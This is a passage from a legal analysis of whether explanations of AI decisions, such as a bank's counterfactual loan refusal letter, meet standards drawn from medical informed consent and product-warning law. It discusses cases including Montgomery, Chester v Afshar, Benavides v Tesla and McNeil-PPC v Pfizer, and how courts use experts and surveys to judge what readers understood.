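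That distinction could reward hospitals for not checking. *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), which the UK Supreme Court followed in *McCulloch*, partly addresses this problem. Under *Duce*, medical experts determine which risks the doctor knew or should have known about, and the court then decides whether those risks were material. Mrs Duce had serious and permanent pain after a hysterectomy. She lost partly because gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand the risk of such pain well enough to have a duty to warn of it. The words "should have known" might cover a hospital that skipped an obvious check, but an individual doctor can rarely test an AI system herself.

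A patient may also object to AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If she has told her doctor that she wants a person to read her scans, the rule from *Rogers* would probably require disclosure however accurate the system is. Another patient might sue because nobody offered her AI. She could point to a study, cited by Berz, of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases, in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors. But Berz rejects the idea that statistics alone can create a duty to use AI, and under *McCulloch*, medical opinion would probably determine whether an AI-assisted diagnosis was a reasonable alternative.

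### What matters after a refusal

Informed consent requires an explanation before the patient chooses, but most explanations of AI decisions come after someone else has decided. An applicant cannot decline a bank's refusal the way a patient can decline surgery. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* that developers and policymakers can still learn from informed consent.

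Menon and colleagues' best argument is that medicine has spent decades on the same problem. A doctor knows far more than her patient, and a complete account would overwhelm him. She may also have relied partly on intuition, so her explanation is partly a justification she composes afterwards. Explanations of opaque models are approximations too. Doctors have learned to fit partial explanations to the patient and the decision, and Menon and colleagues want AI explanations to be similarly selective, with more detail where the stakes are higher.

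They also answer the objection about timing. A patient often has little choice beyond taking her doctor's advice or seeking another opinion, but her doctor still owes her the information out of respect for her as someone who can think about her own situation. By the same reasoning, the bank owes the applicant an explanation even if nothing she does can change the result. But respect doesn't determine which facts the bank should include. Menon and colleagues recognise this gap and advise policymakers to state the purpose of any explanation they require.

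They concede that the analogy with medicine is imperfect. Informed consent grew out of a relationship between two people, so it suits explanations of individual decisions better than explanations of a whole model. It has also weakened in practice, as hospitals have turned consent forms into protection against lawsuits. Everyone on the research team had filled out a long form at the dentist without reading it. They also cite an experiment in drafting rules for AI explanations, in which a poor explanation could easily satisfy the wording of a rule. Doctors at least correct one another through training and reputation, but computer scientists have no comparable system.

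The missing relationship is the most serious of these limits for a bank, because the bank cannot hold the dialogue expected of a doctor under *Montgomery* and has to anticipate the applicant's questions instead.

"Material" therefore needs a new definition. A fact about an AI decision is material if a reasonable person in the recipient's position would be likely to give it weight in deciding whether to contest the decision, correct the data behind it, or apply again. The refused applicant needs different facts for each:

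- To contest the refusal, she needs to know the main reasons for it, which a counterfactual explanation does not give her, and who can review it.
- To correct the data, she needs the values that the bank used and where it got them. If she really had $14,000 and the bank recorded $4,000, that one figure is worth more to her than any account of the model.
- To apply again, she needs to know the limits of the bank's advice, including whether it will still hold when she is older and earns more.

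The bank's letter would fail this test, because the limit it leaves out could change what she does for the next two years. A disclosure threshold based on size would not fix the letter, because a bank that reported only the two largest contributions in her feature attribution, balance and income, would omit age, which could be what makes her plan fail. Whitaker's surgeon made a similar mistake if he thought a risk of one in 14,000 was too small to mention to a woman with one good eye.

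The addition from *Rogers* also helps here. If a bank asks applicants when they hope to reapply, it should know that age is material to this applicant, who plans to reapply in two years. A bank that never asks could say that it did not know, although a court might answer that people often need years to save $10,000.

### Proving that the omission mattered

Under *Canterbury*, failing to disclose a risk has legal consequences only if the risk occurs and harms the patient, and proper disclosure would have led to a decision against the treatment. Courts disagree about whose decision to consider.

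The D.C. Circuit chose to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. It thought that a patient's own testimony would be little more than a guess, influenced by the injury that followed, and it did not want to expose doctors to "the patient's hindsight and bitterness". The court accepted that patients may refuse treatment for any reason that appeals to them, but under this objective test a patient with a sincere but uncommon reason could lose her claim.

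British courts ask what the actual patient would have done if warned of the risk. The trial judge in *Montgomery* did not believe the patient's evidence that she would have chosen a caesarean section. The UK Supreme Court overturned that finding, largely because her doctor had testified that she would "no doubt" have requested one. Mrs Duce had insisted on her operation and refused to consider other treatments, so her claim failed on causation as well.

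*Chester v Afshar* (2004) relaxed the causation requirement. A surgeon did not warn Chester of a 1–2% risk that an operation on her back would cause serious nerve damage, which occurred. The trial judge found that a warning would have led her to seek further advice and not have the operation when she did, but that she might have had it later at the same risk. A majority of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still found for her, because the duty to warn would otherwise be worthless to patients who need time to think. Lord Hoffmann dissented, comparing Chester to a gambler who learns the odds on a roulette number and comes back to bet on it the following week, when the odds are the same.

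In product cases, some American courts go further and presume that a user would have read and followed an adequate warning. The manufacturer must then prove otherwise, for instance by showing that this user ignored similar warnings. The court in *Reyes*, the polio vaccine case, applied this "heeding presumption".

All these rules suit a person who could have avoided the harm by refusing an operation or a product. The loan applicant has to prove that a better letter would have changed what she did, and also that acting differently would have got her a better result, which depends on a decision by the bank or another lender.

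She could probably prove the first of these on the objective test, since a prudent person who learned that $14,000 might not be enough at 34 would ask the bank before saving for two years. *Chester* would help her very little. The complication in that case occurs in only one or two patients in 100, so a later operation would probably have gone well, but a scoring model that has not changed will normally refuse the same application every time. The heeding presumption works for warnings with one obvious response, such as not driving after taking a drug. An applicant given a better explanation might have contested the refusal, saved faster or gone elsewhere, and a court would have to decide which of these to presume.

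The effect of a different plan could be easier to prove here than in medicine, because the bank can run its model again on the plan that the applicant says she would have followed, whereas nobody can repeat a birth with a caesarean section. This works only if the bank has kept the version of the model it used. Berz argues that courts in medical cases may draw inferences against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information within its control, and the same reasoning would apply to a bank that deleted its old model.

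If the better result depended on another lender's decision, English law allows a claim for a lost chance. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the applicant would have to prove that she would probably have applied elsewhere and had a real chance of success. If that chance was 40% and the other loan would have saved her $5,000, she could recover $2,000.

### What a poor explanation costs

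In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale described the interest that negligence law protects as a person's physical and psychiatric integrity. A bad loan letter seldom damages either. The applicant's distress would count only if it amounted to a psychological injury, a distinction the Supreme Court of Canada drew in *Mustapha*. The loss of an informed choice is not enough in England either, where the Court of Appeal refused in *Shaw v Kovac* (2017) to compensate a patient's lost autonomy separately from the physical harm.

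The applicant's loss is mainly financial and smaller than it first appears. After two years she still has the $10,000 she saved. If a better explanation would have got her the loan, she has lost whatever it would have brought her in the meantime. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence, but they make an exception for careless statements on which someone reasonably relies. The House of Lords recognised the exception in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), which concerned a bank's assurance that one of its customers was creditworthy. The bank escaped liability because it had given the assurance "without responsibility".

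This exception covers misleading advice better than silence, because an applicant can rely on a bank's advice to raise her balance to $14,000 but has nothing to rely on if the bank gives no reasons. Liability on this basis could therefore lead banks to explain less or to attach a disclaimer. A statute that requires an explanation can prevent the first response, and it can give applicants a right to an explanation whether or not they have suffered a loss.

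A patient whose cancer went unnoticed because her doctor relied on an AI system has an obvious physical injury. But if her complaint is that nobody told her about the AI, she must show that knowing would have made a difference. She loses if she would have accepted the AI's reading anyway, or if a second human reader would probably have missed the tumour too.

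## When a warning is clear enough

A bank can include every material fact in a letter and still put the important one where nobody looks, or word it so that readers draw the wrong conclusion. American courts have dealt with both failures in product liability cases where injured people argue that a manufacturer's warning was inadequate.

### The rule and its factors

The current summary of this law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or prevented a foreseeable risk of harm, and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Comment i, the official note on adequacy, concedes that courts have no easy guideline for judging a warning. It asks them to consider the warning's content and comprehensibility, the force of its language, and who is likely to use the product.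 It also says that a plaintiff's ability to imagine a better warning after an accident does not prove that the original was inadequate.

Judges and juries do not always heed that caution. According to FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels*, they often conclude that a warning must have been inadequate because someone got hurt. Following an industry standard would not guarantee a company protection either. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported cases and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards mainly as evidence, including in disputes about warnings.

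James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the Restatement, later proposed a remedy that would require plaintiffs to put forward a "reasonable alternative warning". A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, calls the idea simple but powerful. For a loan letter, a plaintiff would have to compare the bank's wording with a proposed alternative instead of making a vague complaint about clarity, and the bank could make the same comparison before sending the letter.

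Expert witnesses have their own checklists. Michael Motley, a communication scholar, has worked on more than 50 cases, about two thirds of them for plaintiffs. Motley (2018), in *Evaluating the adequacy of warnings*, lists eight criteria, which overlap heavily with the factors in court decisions. Most of them come down to five questions:

1. Will the user notice the warning? Motley often sees warnings on the bottom of a box, or in print too small to read without a magnifying glass.
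2. Does it name the hazard and the consequence? The VapoRub label told users not to put the product in a container in which they were heating water, because the mixture might splatter. That passage did not mention burns. Judge Parker, in *Calvit v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Co* (2002), left the jury to decide whether the label would deter an ordinary reasonable user.
3. Does it explain how to avoid the hazard? A sign on a motorised gate that killed an eight-year-old boy advised monthly safety tests, but the manufacturer had not explained anywhere how to do one.
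4. Does the tone match the danger? A decal in a three-wheeled vehicle for parking officers read "Sudden hard turns can cause upset", a mild way of telling drivers that it could tip over and kill them.
5. Does anything else undercut it? The maker of a chin-up bar argued that users had to screw brackets into the door frame, but the photograph on the box showed a man using the bar without any.

Motley thinks that failing one or two criteria is often enough to make a warning inadequate.

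### A dropped phone and a parked car

*Benavides v. Tesla* applied these factors to an AI product. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 miles per hour when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

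Tesla asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to rule before trial that its warnings were adequate. Judge Beth Bloom refused in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under Florida law, a warning has to be intense enough to make a reasonable person take care in proportion to the danger. Its adequacy does not depend on what the particular user understood.

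Tesla had warned McGee in two places. Whenever he switched on the steering function, the car's display showed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The message was hard to miss and included how to avoid a crash. But it left out what could happen if he ignored it, so Bloom considered it closer to an instruction than a warning.

The owner's manual repeatedly warned of serious injury or death, restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, and explained that the cruise control could not detect every object, especially above 50 miles per hour. These warnings seemed accurate, clear and unambiguous to Bloom, but McGee had never read them. That would normally defeat a claim in Florida, because a better warning does not help someone who never reads it. The law makes an exception when the manufacturer's choices caused the user to miss the warning.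 An expert for the plaintiffs testified that the manual was hard to reach on the car's touchscreen, so Bloom left the question to the jury.

The plaintiffs also argued that the car's alerts did too little to keep drivers attentive. In the three months McGee owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, which cut off his use of Autopilot. He often got it back quickly by pulling over, putting the car into park and driving on, so the penalty did not convey a danger of death.

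Tesla's best argument was that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard Tesla's claims about it. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called cars on Autopilot safer than human drivers, and a Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk, but Bloom had to consider whether the danger was obvious to the average consumer.

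McGee's testimony is the most useful evidence in the case for anyone who writes explanations. He knew that he was responsible for driving and that the car would not stop for signs, but he also thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would stop for a parked car. He understood the instruction to pay attention, but his false belief about the car made it seem less important. The refused applicant could make a similar mistake. She may know that the bank has promised her nothing and still believe that $14,000 will be enough.

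Bloom had decided only that a jury could find the warnings inadequate. In August 2025 the jury awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla objected that references to Musk's statements had misled the jurors. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), adds that the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, and that in July 2026 three state attorneys general asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The plaintiffs also challenged the car's design, so the award is not a judgment on the warnings alone.

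Not being the driver helped the victims. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. With the same division of fault, a driver would have recovered nothing in most states. An applicant who sues over a letter she misread is in the driver's position, so she could recover nothing if a court blamed her more than the bank.

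### True words and false impressions

A text can mislead without containing a false sentence. The US Supreme Court accepted this in *Donaldson v. Read Magazine* (1948), a case about advertisements for a puzzle contest. Motley describes a hunter who went deaf while using ear protectors that promised "maximum possible protection". The defence pointed to small print hinting that maximum protection meant wearing ear muffs as well, but nobody in the brochures' two dozen photographs was wearing ear muffs. The bank's advice about the $14,000 has the same flaw.

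California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, took Tesla to an administrative judge over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had long argued that an aircraft's autopilot needs a pilot too. In 2024 it also argued that its many disclosures about active supervision kept its statements from misleading anyone, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

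The judge rejected Tesla's case, and the DMV adopted the judge's findings in December 2025. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that both names were misleading. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the judge's reasons. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" simply false, even though Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take it literally. The judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than simply false, but concluded that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead and that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot did not need constant attention. The FTC's rule for advertisements with two reasonable meanings leads to the same result.

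Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that the company also sued to overturn the DMV's findings, arguing mainly that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused.

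The evidence of what the public understood was thin in *Benavides* and disputed in California. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* cited a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. They also cited the federal road safety regulator's view that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and an expert who admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users.

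Tesla has used what appears to be the same German survey in its own defence. It reported that 98% of customers understood that the driver must keep control at all times, while 7% said the name had made them believe the car was fully autonomous and needed no supervision. The 98% figure is weak evidence, because the survey repeated Tesla's messages to customers and then asked whether they had understood them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% said both that they had to keep control and that the name had led them to think the car needed no supervision. They resemble McGee, who knew the driver had to keep control but misunderstood what the car could do.

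In the California case, the judge considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing. Electrek, which is very critical of Tesla, writes that the company's own poll found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. It would be hard to argue that a third is less than the FTC's "significant minority", but 7% would be debatable. However, "fully autonomous" and "partly confused" are different mistakes, and neither is quite the mistake McGee made. A survey about his crash should have asked drivers whether a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked vehicle. A survey about the bank's letter should likewise ask whether the bank would lend to someone who has $14,000 in two years' time, rather than whether the letter is clear.

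### When more text hides the warning

Judges and juries usually consider one missing sentence at a time, so adding it seems to have almost no downside. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that leaving out a warning can therefore look negligent even if the warning would have prevented only a few injuries. Manufacturers respond by adding warnings, and users may stop paying attention. Bloom's order reproduces 16 passages from the Tesla manual, spread over more than 20 pages.

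The parking officers' vehicle shows how a long list can fail. Its decal had nine warnings, starting with obvious ones such as to remain seated. The warning about hard turns came further down, and another warning was to avoid sudden stops. When a truck pulled out in front of one officer, she swerved and fell out as the vehicle tipped over on top of her. Motley doubts that she was thinking about the decal then, but she could not have avoided the truck without ignoring one of its warnings. The manufacturer had copied the text from a warehouse vehicle, for which the advice about sudden stops made sense. A bank that pastes the same list of cautions into every refusal letter could make the same mistake.

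In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring disclosure fail so regularly that legislators should stop relying on them. Most people do not read disclosures, and many who do cannot understand or use them. One long disclosure can overwhelm a reader, and short ones add up because the same person gets them from doctors, websites, insurers and shops. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't expect simpler wording to solve this, because the choices themselves are complicated and a simple text leaves the complications out.

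The best reply is that some short disclosures have changed what people do. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, reports a field experiment with a chain of payday lenders. Showing some borrowers how the fees on a payday loan add up in dollars if they keep renewing it reduced the take-up of loans by about 11% over the next four months. Motley also cites a 1997 statistical analysis of the available experiments on product warnings, which found that warnings make people behave more safely.

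An 11% reduction means most people carried on borrowing, so the experiment doesn't refute Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general pessimism. But it does show that a few well-chosen figures can help at the moment of decision, even in a market full of paperwork. The refused applicant is also easier to reach than most readers, because the letter concerns her own application. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that no short letter could teach her how the scoring model works, but the bank can prevent her most expensive mistake without doing so.

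### Rewriting the bank's letter

An alternative to the bank's original letter could read:

> We have refused your loan application. Our computer model would have approved it if your balance had been $14,000 instead of $4,000 and everything else had been the same. We could still refuse you after you have saved the money, because you will be older and your income may have changed. Before you start saving, call us and tell us your plan. We will run it through the model and tell you the result.

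A complete letter would also give the main reasons for the refusal and explain how to challenge it, under separate headings so that the advice about saving is still easy to find.

The first factor, whether readers notice the warning, applies unchanged to the bank's letter. The alternative puts the limit directly after the figure it qualifies. If the bank put the limit on a linked web page instead, the applicant might never see it, as McGee never saw the warnings in his manual.

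Naming the hazard is harder for a bank than for a manufacturer. A knife maker can find the danger by looking at the knife, but here the danger is a wrong conclusion that the applicant might draw, so the bank first has to find out which wrong conclusions people draw. The alternative addresses the belief that $14,000 guarantees approval, and names a second refusal as the consequence. It doesn't correct a reader who thinks her balance was the main reason for the first refusal.

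The rule against undercutting a warning applies in full to AI explanations. If the bank headed the letter "Your path to approval", or its app showed the applicant a progress bar filling towards $14,000, she could reasonably trust the heading or the bar over the warning in the second paragraph.

The other two factors apply only when there is a hazard the reader can avoid. The applicant can avoid hers by calling before she saves. Someone whose refusal is final, or was based on his age, may have nothing to avoid. He may still want to know why the bank refused him, but product law offers little help in judging whether the bank explained its reasons well, because product warnings are meant to change what people do.

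Tone is difficult to get right for a related reason. A chin-up bar's maker does little harm by sounding too alarming, since at worst a few customers fit brackets they did not need. But a loan applicant who reads an alarming letter may give up on a loan she would have got. The right tone depends on how likely her plan is to fail, which the bank can check by running it through its model. If the model approves the plan, a stern warning would also mislead her.

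## How courts find out what a recipient would have understood

The bank can run an applicant's savings plan through its model, but that won't show how people read the letter. A judge or jury also needs to know how people read it to decide what a reasonable recipient would have understood. American courts hear expert witnesses in disputes over warnings, but when a company wrote the text for the public, many judges refuse to let an expert testify about what its readers would have understood.

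The assumption is partly right, because a dispute about understanding can involve four kinds of evidence. If the refused applicant sued over her letter, the court might want to know:

- what she herself understood, which she can testify about
- what the bank should have told her, such as how her age affects the score, which takes someone who knows the model
- how people notice and read letters like this one, which a psychologist or a survey might show
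- whether the letter was adequate, which the trier of fact decides.

The applicant can testify without an expert, and courts routinely hear experts on the facts a provider should have disclosed. Judges disagree mainly about whether to hear experts on how people read warnings, because such testimony easily becomes an opinion on whether the warning was good enough.

### What an expert has to show

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a person qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an opinion if the side calling that person shows that four things are more likely than not:

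1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the trier of fact to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony has a basis in sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The official notes explain the first condition by quoting a 1952 law review article's test of whether an "untrained layman" could decide the issue intelligently without a specialist. If so, the expert would waste the court's time. The reliability conditions grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science away from juries. The Court suggested five factors: whether anyone can test the theory or has tested it, whether it has been through peer review, how often the technique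 gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the scientific community accepts it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this duty to testimony from experts who are not scientists.

A judge can therefore exclude a warnings expert because the jurors already know enough, or because the expert's method is poor. The second reason has become more prominent since the rule on expert testimony changed in December 2023. Daniel Capra, who advises the committee that drafts the rules, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that many judges had been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly, although the rule already required the judge to check both first. The amendment made that requirement explicit. It also changed the rule's fourth condition so that judges look at the opinion itself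 and exclude it if it goes further than the method allows.

The committee worried mainly about forensic experts who claim that their methods never fail. But one objection to a special rule for forensics was that courts also admit other questionable disciplines. Capra gives the example of human factors, the study of how people interact with products and their surroundings. Most warnings experts come from this field.

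The official note on the amendment to Rule 702 justifies the judge's role partly on the ground that jurors may lack the knowledge to tell when a conclusion goes beyond what a method can support. This weakens the case for trusting jurors to judge explanations unaided. The rule is meant to protect jurors from such out-of-scope inferences, and an applicant who reads the bank's counterfactual as a promise makes the same kind of mistake.

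### Rulings that jurors need no help

In the 2002 VapoRub ruling, an early example of a judge who thought jurors could manage without expert help, Judge Parker barred both sides from calling a human factors expert. He compared such experts to a "jack of all trades." The injured customer's expert would have testified that people who use a product repeatedly skip the directions and look only at the warnings. Parker accepted that human factors experts may help manufacturers design labels, but it is hard to see why the same knowledge could not help a juror. He had a better objection to this particular witness, who had also interpreted the law and declared that the lack of an adequate warning caused the injuries.

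Judge Kurt Engelhardt made a similar objection in *In Re: FEMA Trailer Formaldehyde Products Liability Litigation* (Eastern District of Louisiana, 2009), a case about formaldehyde fumes in emergency housing trailers. Lila Laux, an industrial psychologist, had relied on other specialists' reports about the trailers and formaldehyde, and concluded that the missing information made the trailer unreasonably dangerous. Engelhardt called her an "über-juror", since the jury could hear from the specialists directly and draw its own conclusion.

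Three months later, in a second order (2009) in the FEMA trailer litigation, Engelhardt allowed another human factors expert, Kenneth Laughery, to testify that a warning was needed, but not that the existing warnings were inadequate. If a court treated an AI explanation the same way, an expert could testify that the bank should have mentioned the applicant's age, and the jury would decide whether the letter had made that point well enough.

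The exclusion in the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Thibodeaux v. Wellmate* (2016) is harder to defend. Part of a water pressure tank ruptured on an oil company's platform and injured a worker, Joel Thibodeaux. His expert was Michael Wogalter, a psychology professor who studies warnings. Wogalter gave three reasons for finding the warnings defective:

- A label on a pipe at the bottom of the tank was outside the operator's central field of view.
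- Research had shown that explicit warnings inform people better than general ones.
- Users might already believe that the tank was safe, so a warning would have to be good enough to change their minds.

Judge Susie Morgan decided that none of this was outside an average juror's understanding, and barred the manufacturer's human factors expert too. Both sides agreed that the manufacturer had put a second label on tanks of this model for years, and Wogalter's report ignored it, which was a serious weakness. Morgan mentioned the omission but did not rely on it, and cross-examination could have exposed it.

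The best reason for these exclusions appears in *American Family Mutual Insurance Company v. Techtronic Industries North America, Inc.*, a 2014 District of Kansas case about a pressure washer that allegedly caused a fire. Judge Kathryn Vratil excluded both Wogalter and the manufacturer's expert because the manual was written for average consumers and the jury would consist of similar people. If a text is meant for people like the jurors, their own reading of it is direct evidence of how its intended readers would understand it.

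That argument works for what a text means but not for whether anyone would notice it. When a lawyer hands jurors a photograph of a label, they cannot tell from it whether they would have seen the label on a pipe near the floor while doing something else. Similarly, a juror who reads the bank's letter as a trial exhibit, knowing that something is wrong with it, reads more carefully than most applicants do at home.

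### An expert may be allowed without being necessary

In the Southern District of New York case *Roman v. Sprint Nextel Corporation et al* (2014), Maria Roman said that her phone had burned her when she carried it under her clothes during an overnight bus trip. Judge Valerie Caproni admitted an expert on warnings, although she wrote that jurors put themselves in the average user's place and need no expert to evaluate a warning. Lawyers sometimes cite the case for the view that jurors need no such expert.

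The witness was Jane Welch, who had a doctorate in English and more than 25 years' experience writing and evaluating product safety information. Caproni let her testify about how an average consumer would perceive the phone's warnings, and whether more warnings would have been futile. Welch thought that a user would have found a warning against wearing the phone meaningless and dismissed it. Roman objected that Welch had done no research for the case. Caproni answered that long experience was enough, and that how people perceive warnings is partly outside a layperson's everyday knowledge. The jurors could still prefer their own judgment.

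Caproni excluded another defence expert, Frank Gomer, because he had stated a legal conclusion and taken sides between the competing engineers. She therefore distinguished information about readers, which may help a jury, from instructions on how to decide. Her approach seems better than Morgan's, but a provider cannot know which one its judge will take.

The Wisconsin Court of Appeals was even more generous about who may testify in *Greg Tanner v. Clifford S. Shoupe* (1999). Tanner was helping someone start a car when the battery exploded in his face. The label from the battery's maker, Exide, warned of explosive gases but not that hammering on the caps could damage them and let a spark in. Tanner wanted to call Stanley Runyan, a mechanic who had taken thousands of batteries apart. The trial judge refused to let Runyan criticise the label because he had no experience writing warnings. The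 appeals court reversed, holding that someone who knows how a product works, how people use it and what makes it dangerous may testify about whether its warnings are adequate.

*Tanner* is weaker support for using warnings experts than it looks, because Exide never argued that the jury could do without specialised knowledge, and *Daubert* did not apply in Wisconsin at the time. The ruling also treats knowledge of a product as a qualification for judging its label, which is risky when the label is for novices. Runyan knew why a damaged cap mattered, just as a data scientist who built the bank's model knows that a counterfactual holds age fixed. The data scientist may find it hard to imagine a reader who doesn't know this.

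Even where the law may not require an expert, a claimant can lose for lack of one, as the newest appeals ruling shows. In *Paul Johnson v. Ridge Tool Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2026), a drain-cleaning machine caught Johnson's glove and twisted his arm. His human factors expert, Cynthia Rando, mostly criticised the user manual, which he had not read. She did not assess the label on the machine, which he had read, and she offered no better wording. The Seventh Circuit upheld her exclusion in August 2026, and Chief Judge Brennan likened such criticism to "talking off the cuff". Brennan thought the claim could probably proceed without an expert, but Johnson's remaining evidence, the label and his own account of the accident, was not enough to reach a jury.

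Brennan also doubted that a clearer label would have helped, since Johnson might have been less likely to read a longer one. In a Georgia case about a Toyota truck left running in a garage, another expert said a horn alert would have changed the driver's behaviour. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Human Factors Expert's Opinions on Alternative Warnings Excluded* (2025), the judge excluded this opinion because it came too late and the expert had given no reasons for it. An applicant who sues over a loan letter should therefore bring alternative wording and, ideally, evidence that people act differently when they read it.

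### Medical experts and specialist readers

Courts rely on experts much more in medical cases, but even there the expert usually supplies medical facts rather than the patient's point of view. Under *Duce*, experts establish the known risks and the court decides which were material. This matches Engelhardt's distinction between whether a warning is needed and whether it is adequate.

Drug and device warnings are different because the reader is a doctor. In the Seventh Circuit's *David Hakim v. Safariland, LLC* (2023), Judge Lee explained that a jury may need an expert to learn how a reasonable specialist would interpret such a warning. He cited an Illinois case that required expert testimony on whether a medicine's label had adequately disclosed a risk of cardiac arrest. The premise that courts rely on experts to say what a reader understood is correct for these warnings, because the jurors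 do not resemble the reader.

Hakim, a police officer, was at a training exercise when a colleague fired a shotgun round at a door hinge and missed. The round was designed to disintegrate on metal, but it hit wood, stayed intact, went through a ceiling and struck Hakim in the spine. The company had written in its literature that the rounds disintegrate on a "hard surface". A jury awarded Hakim $7.5 million for the inadequate warning, although he had called no expert witness on the warning.

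The company argued that he had needed an expert because its customers were trained specialists. The Seventh Circuit replied that the customers' training did not settle whether an expert was needed. It said an expert is necessary if lay jurors could not otherwise understand the risk and the warning, but jurors can work out for themselves whether wood is a hard surface. The Third Circuit (2025), applying Pennsylvania law, also required experts only for complicated questions beyond a jury's knowledge.

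Under the *Hakim* approach, a court would probably require an expert if a doctor had misread a feature attribution attached to a stroke estimate. Jurors could read the bank's letter without help because it is in plain English, but they would need an expert on the model behind it. A feature attribution sent to a loan applicant falls between these two cases. Jurors would need somebody to explain what a score of −15 for her balance means, but if they cannot follow the chart without that explanation, their difficulty is evidence that the applicant could not follow it either. Jurors' confusion over a drug label is not evidence that its intended readers would be confused, because the label was not written for jurors.

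### Asking readers instead of experts

A survey replaces one expert's opinion about what readers understand with answers from many readers, though an expert normally still has to design the survey and defend it in court. Judges once worried that the answers were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court by people whom nobody can cross-examine. The official note to Rule 703, which covers the material an expert may rely on, calls the hearsay question relatively fruitless and focuses on whether the survey's techniques were valid.

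Surveys are common evidence in trademark cases, where the dispute is often about whether buyers mistake one company's product for another's. In false advertising cases, they show what message people take from an advertisement. One such case, *McNeil-PPC, Inc. v. Pfizer Inc.* (Southern District of New York, 2005), is a good model for AI explanations. According to the opinion, Pfizer advertised in 2004 that Listerine mouthwash was "as effective as floss" against plaque and gingivitis, a mild gum disease. The television commercial added that clinical studies proved it.

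According to Quimbee's summary of *McNeil-PPC, Inc. v. Pfizer Inc*, people in Pfizer's study used either Listerine or floss for six months, and the Listerine group ended with fewer symptoms. The researchers suspected that many in the floss group had not flossed regularly. McNeil-PPC, which makes floss, sued. In its survey, about 30% of consumers took Pfizer's commercial to mean that they could replace floss with Listerine. Other evidence showed that floss helped against periodontitis, a more serious gum disease, but Listerine did not.

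CBS News reported that the advertisements also warned that nothing replaces flossing. Judge Denny Chin still found the implicit message "false and misleading", according to Fox News' *Listerine No Replacement for Floss, Judge Says*, and he ordered Pfizer to stop the campaign. The finding depended on both the survey, which established what people concluded, and the dental evidence, which established that their conclusion was wrong.

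Debt collection cases show when a court can do without a survey. In the Seventh Circuit's *Caldean M. Chuway v. National Action Financial Services Inc* (2004), a letter asked Chuway, a credit card customer, to pay a balance of $367.42 and then gave a phone number for her "most current balance information". Chuway testified that she could not tell whether the collector wanted $367.42 or more. The collector argued that she needed a survey or similar evidence to show that the letter would confuse people.

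Judge Richard Posner rejected such a strict rule. He wrote that if a letter is plainly unclear, the claimant's own credible testimony is enough, provided she is representative of the people who receive it. If it is doubtful whether the letter would confuse them, she needs more evidence, such as a careful survey. Posner considered this letter plainly unclear, partly because it had confused all the judges until the collector's lawyer explained it.

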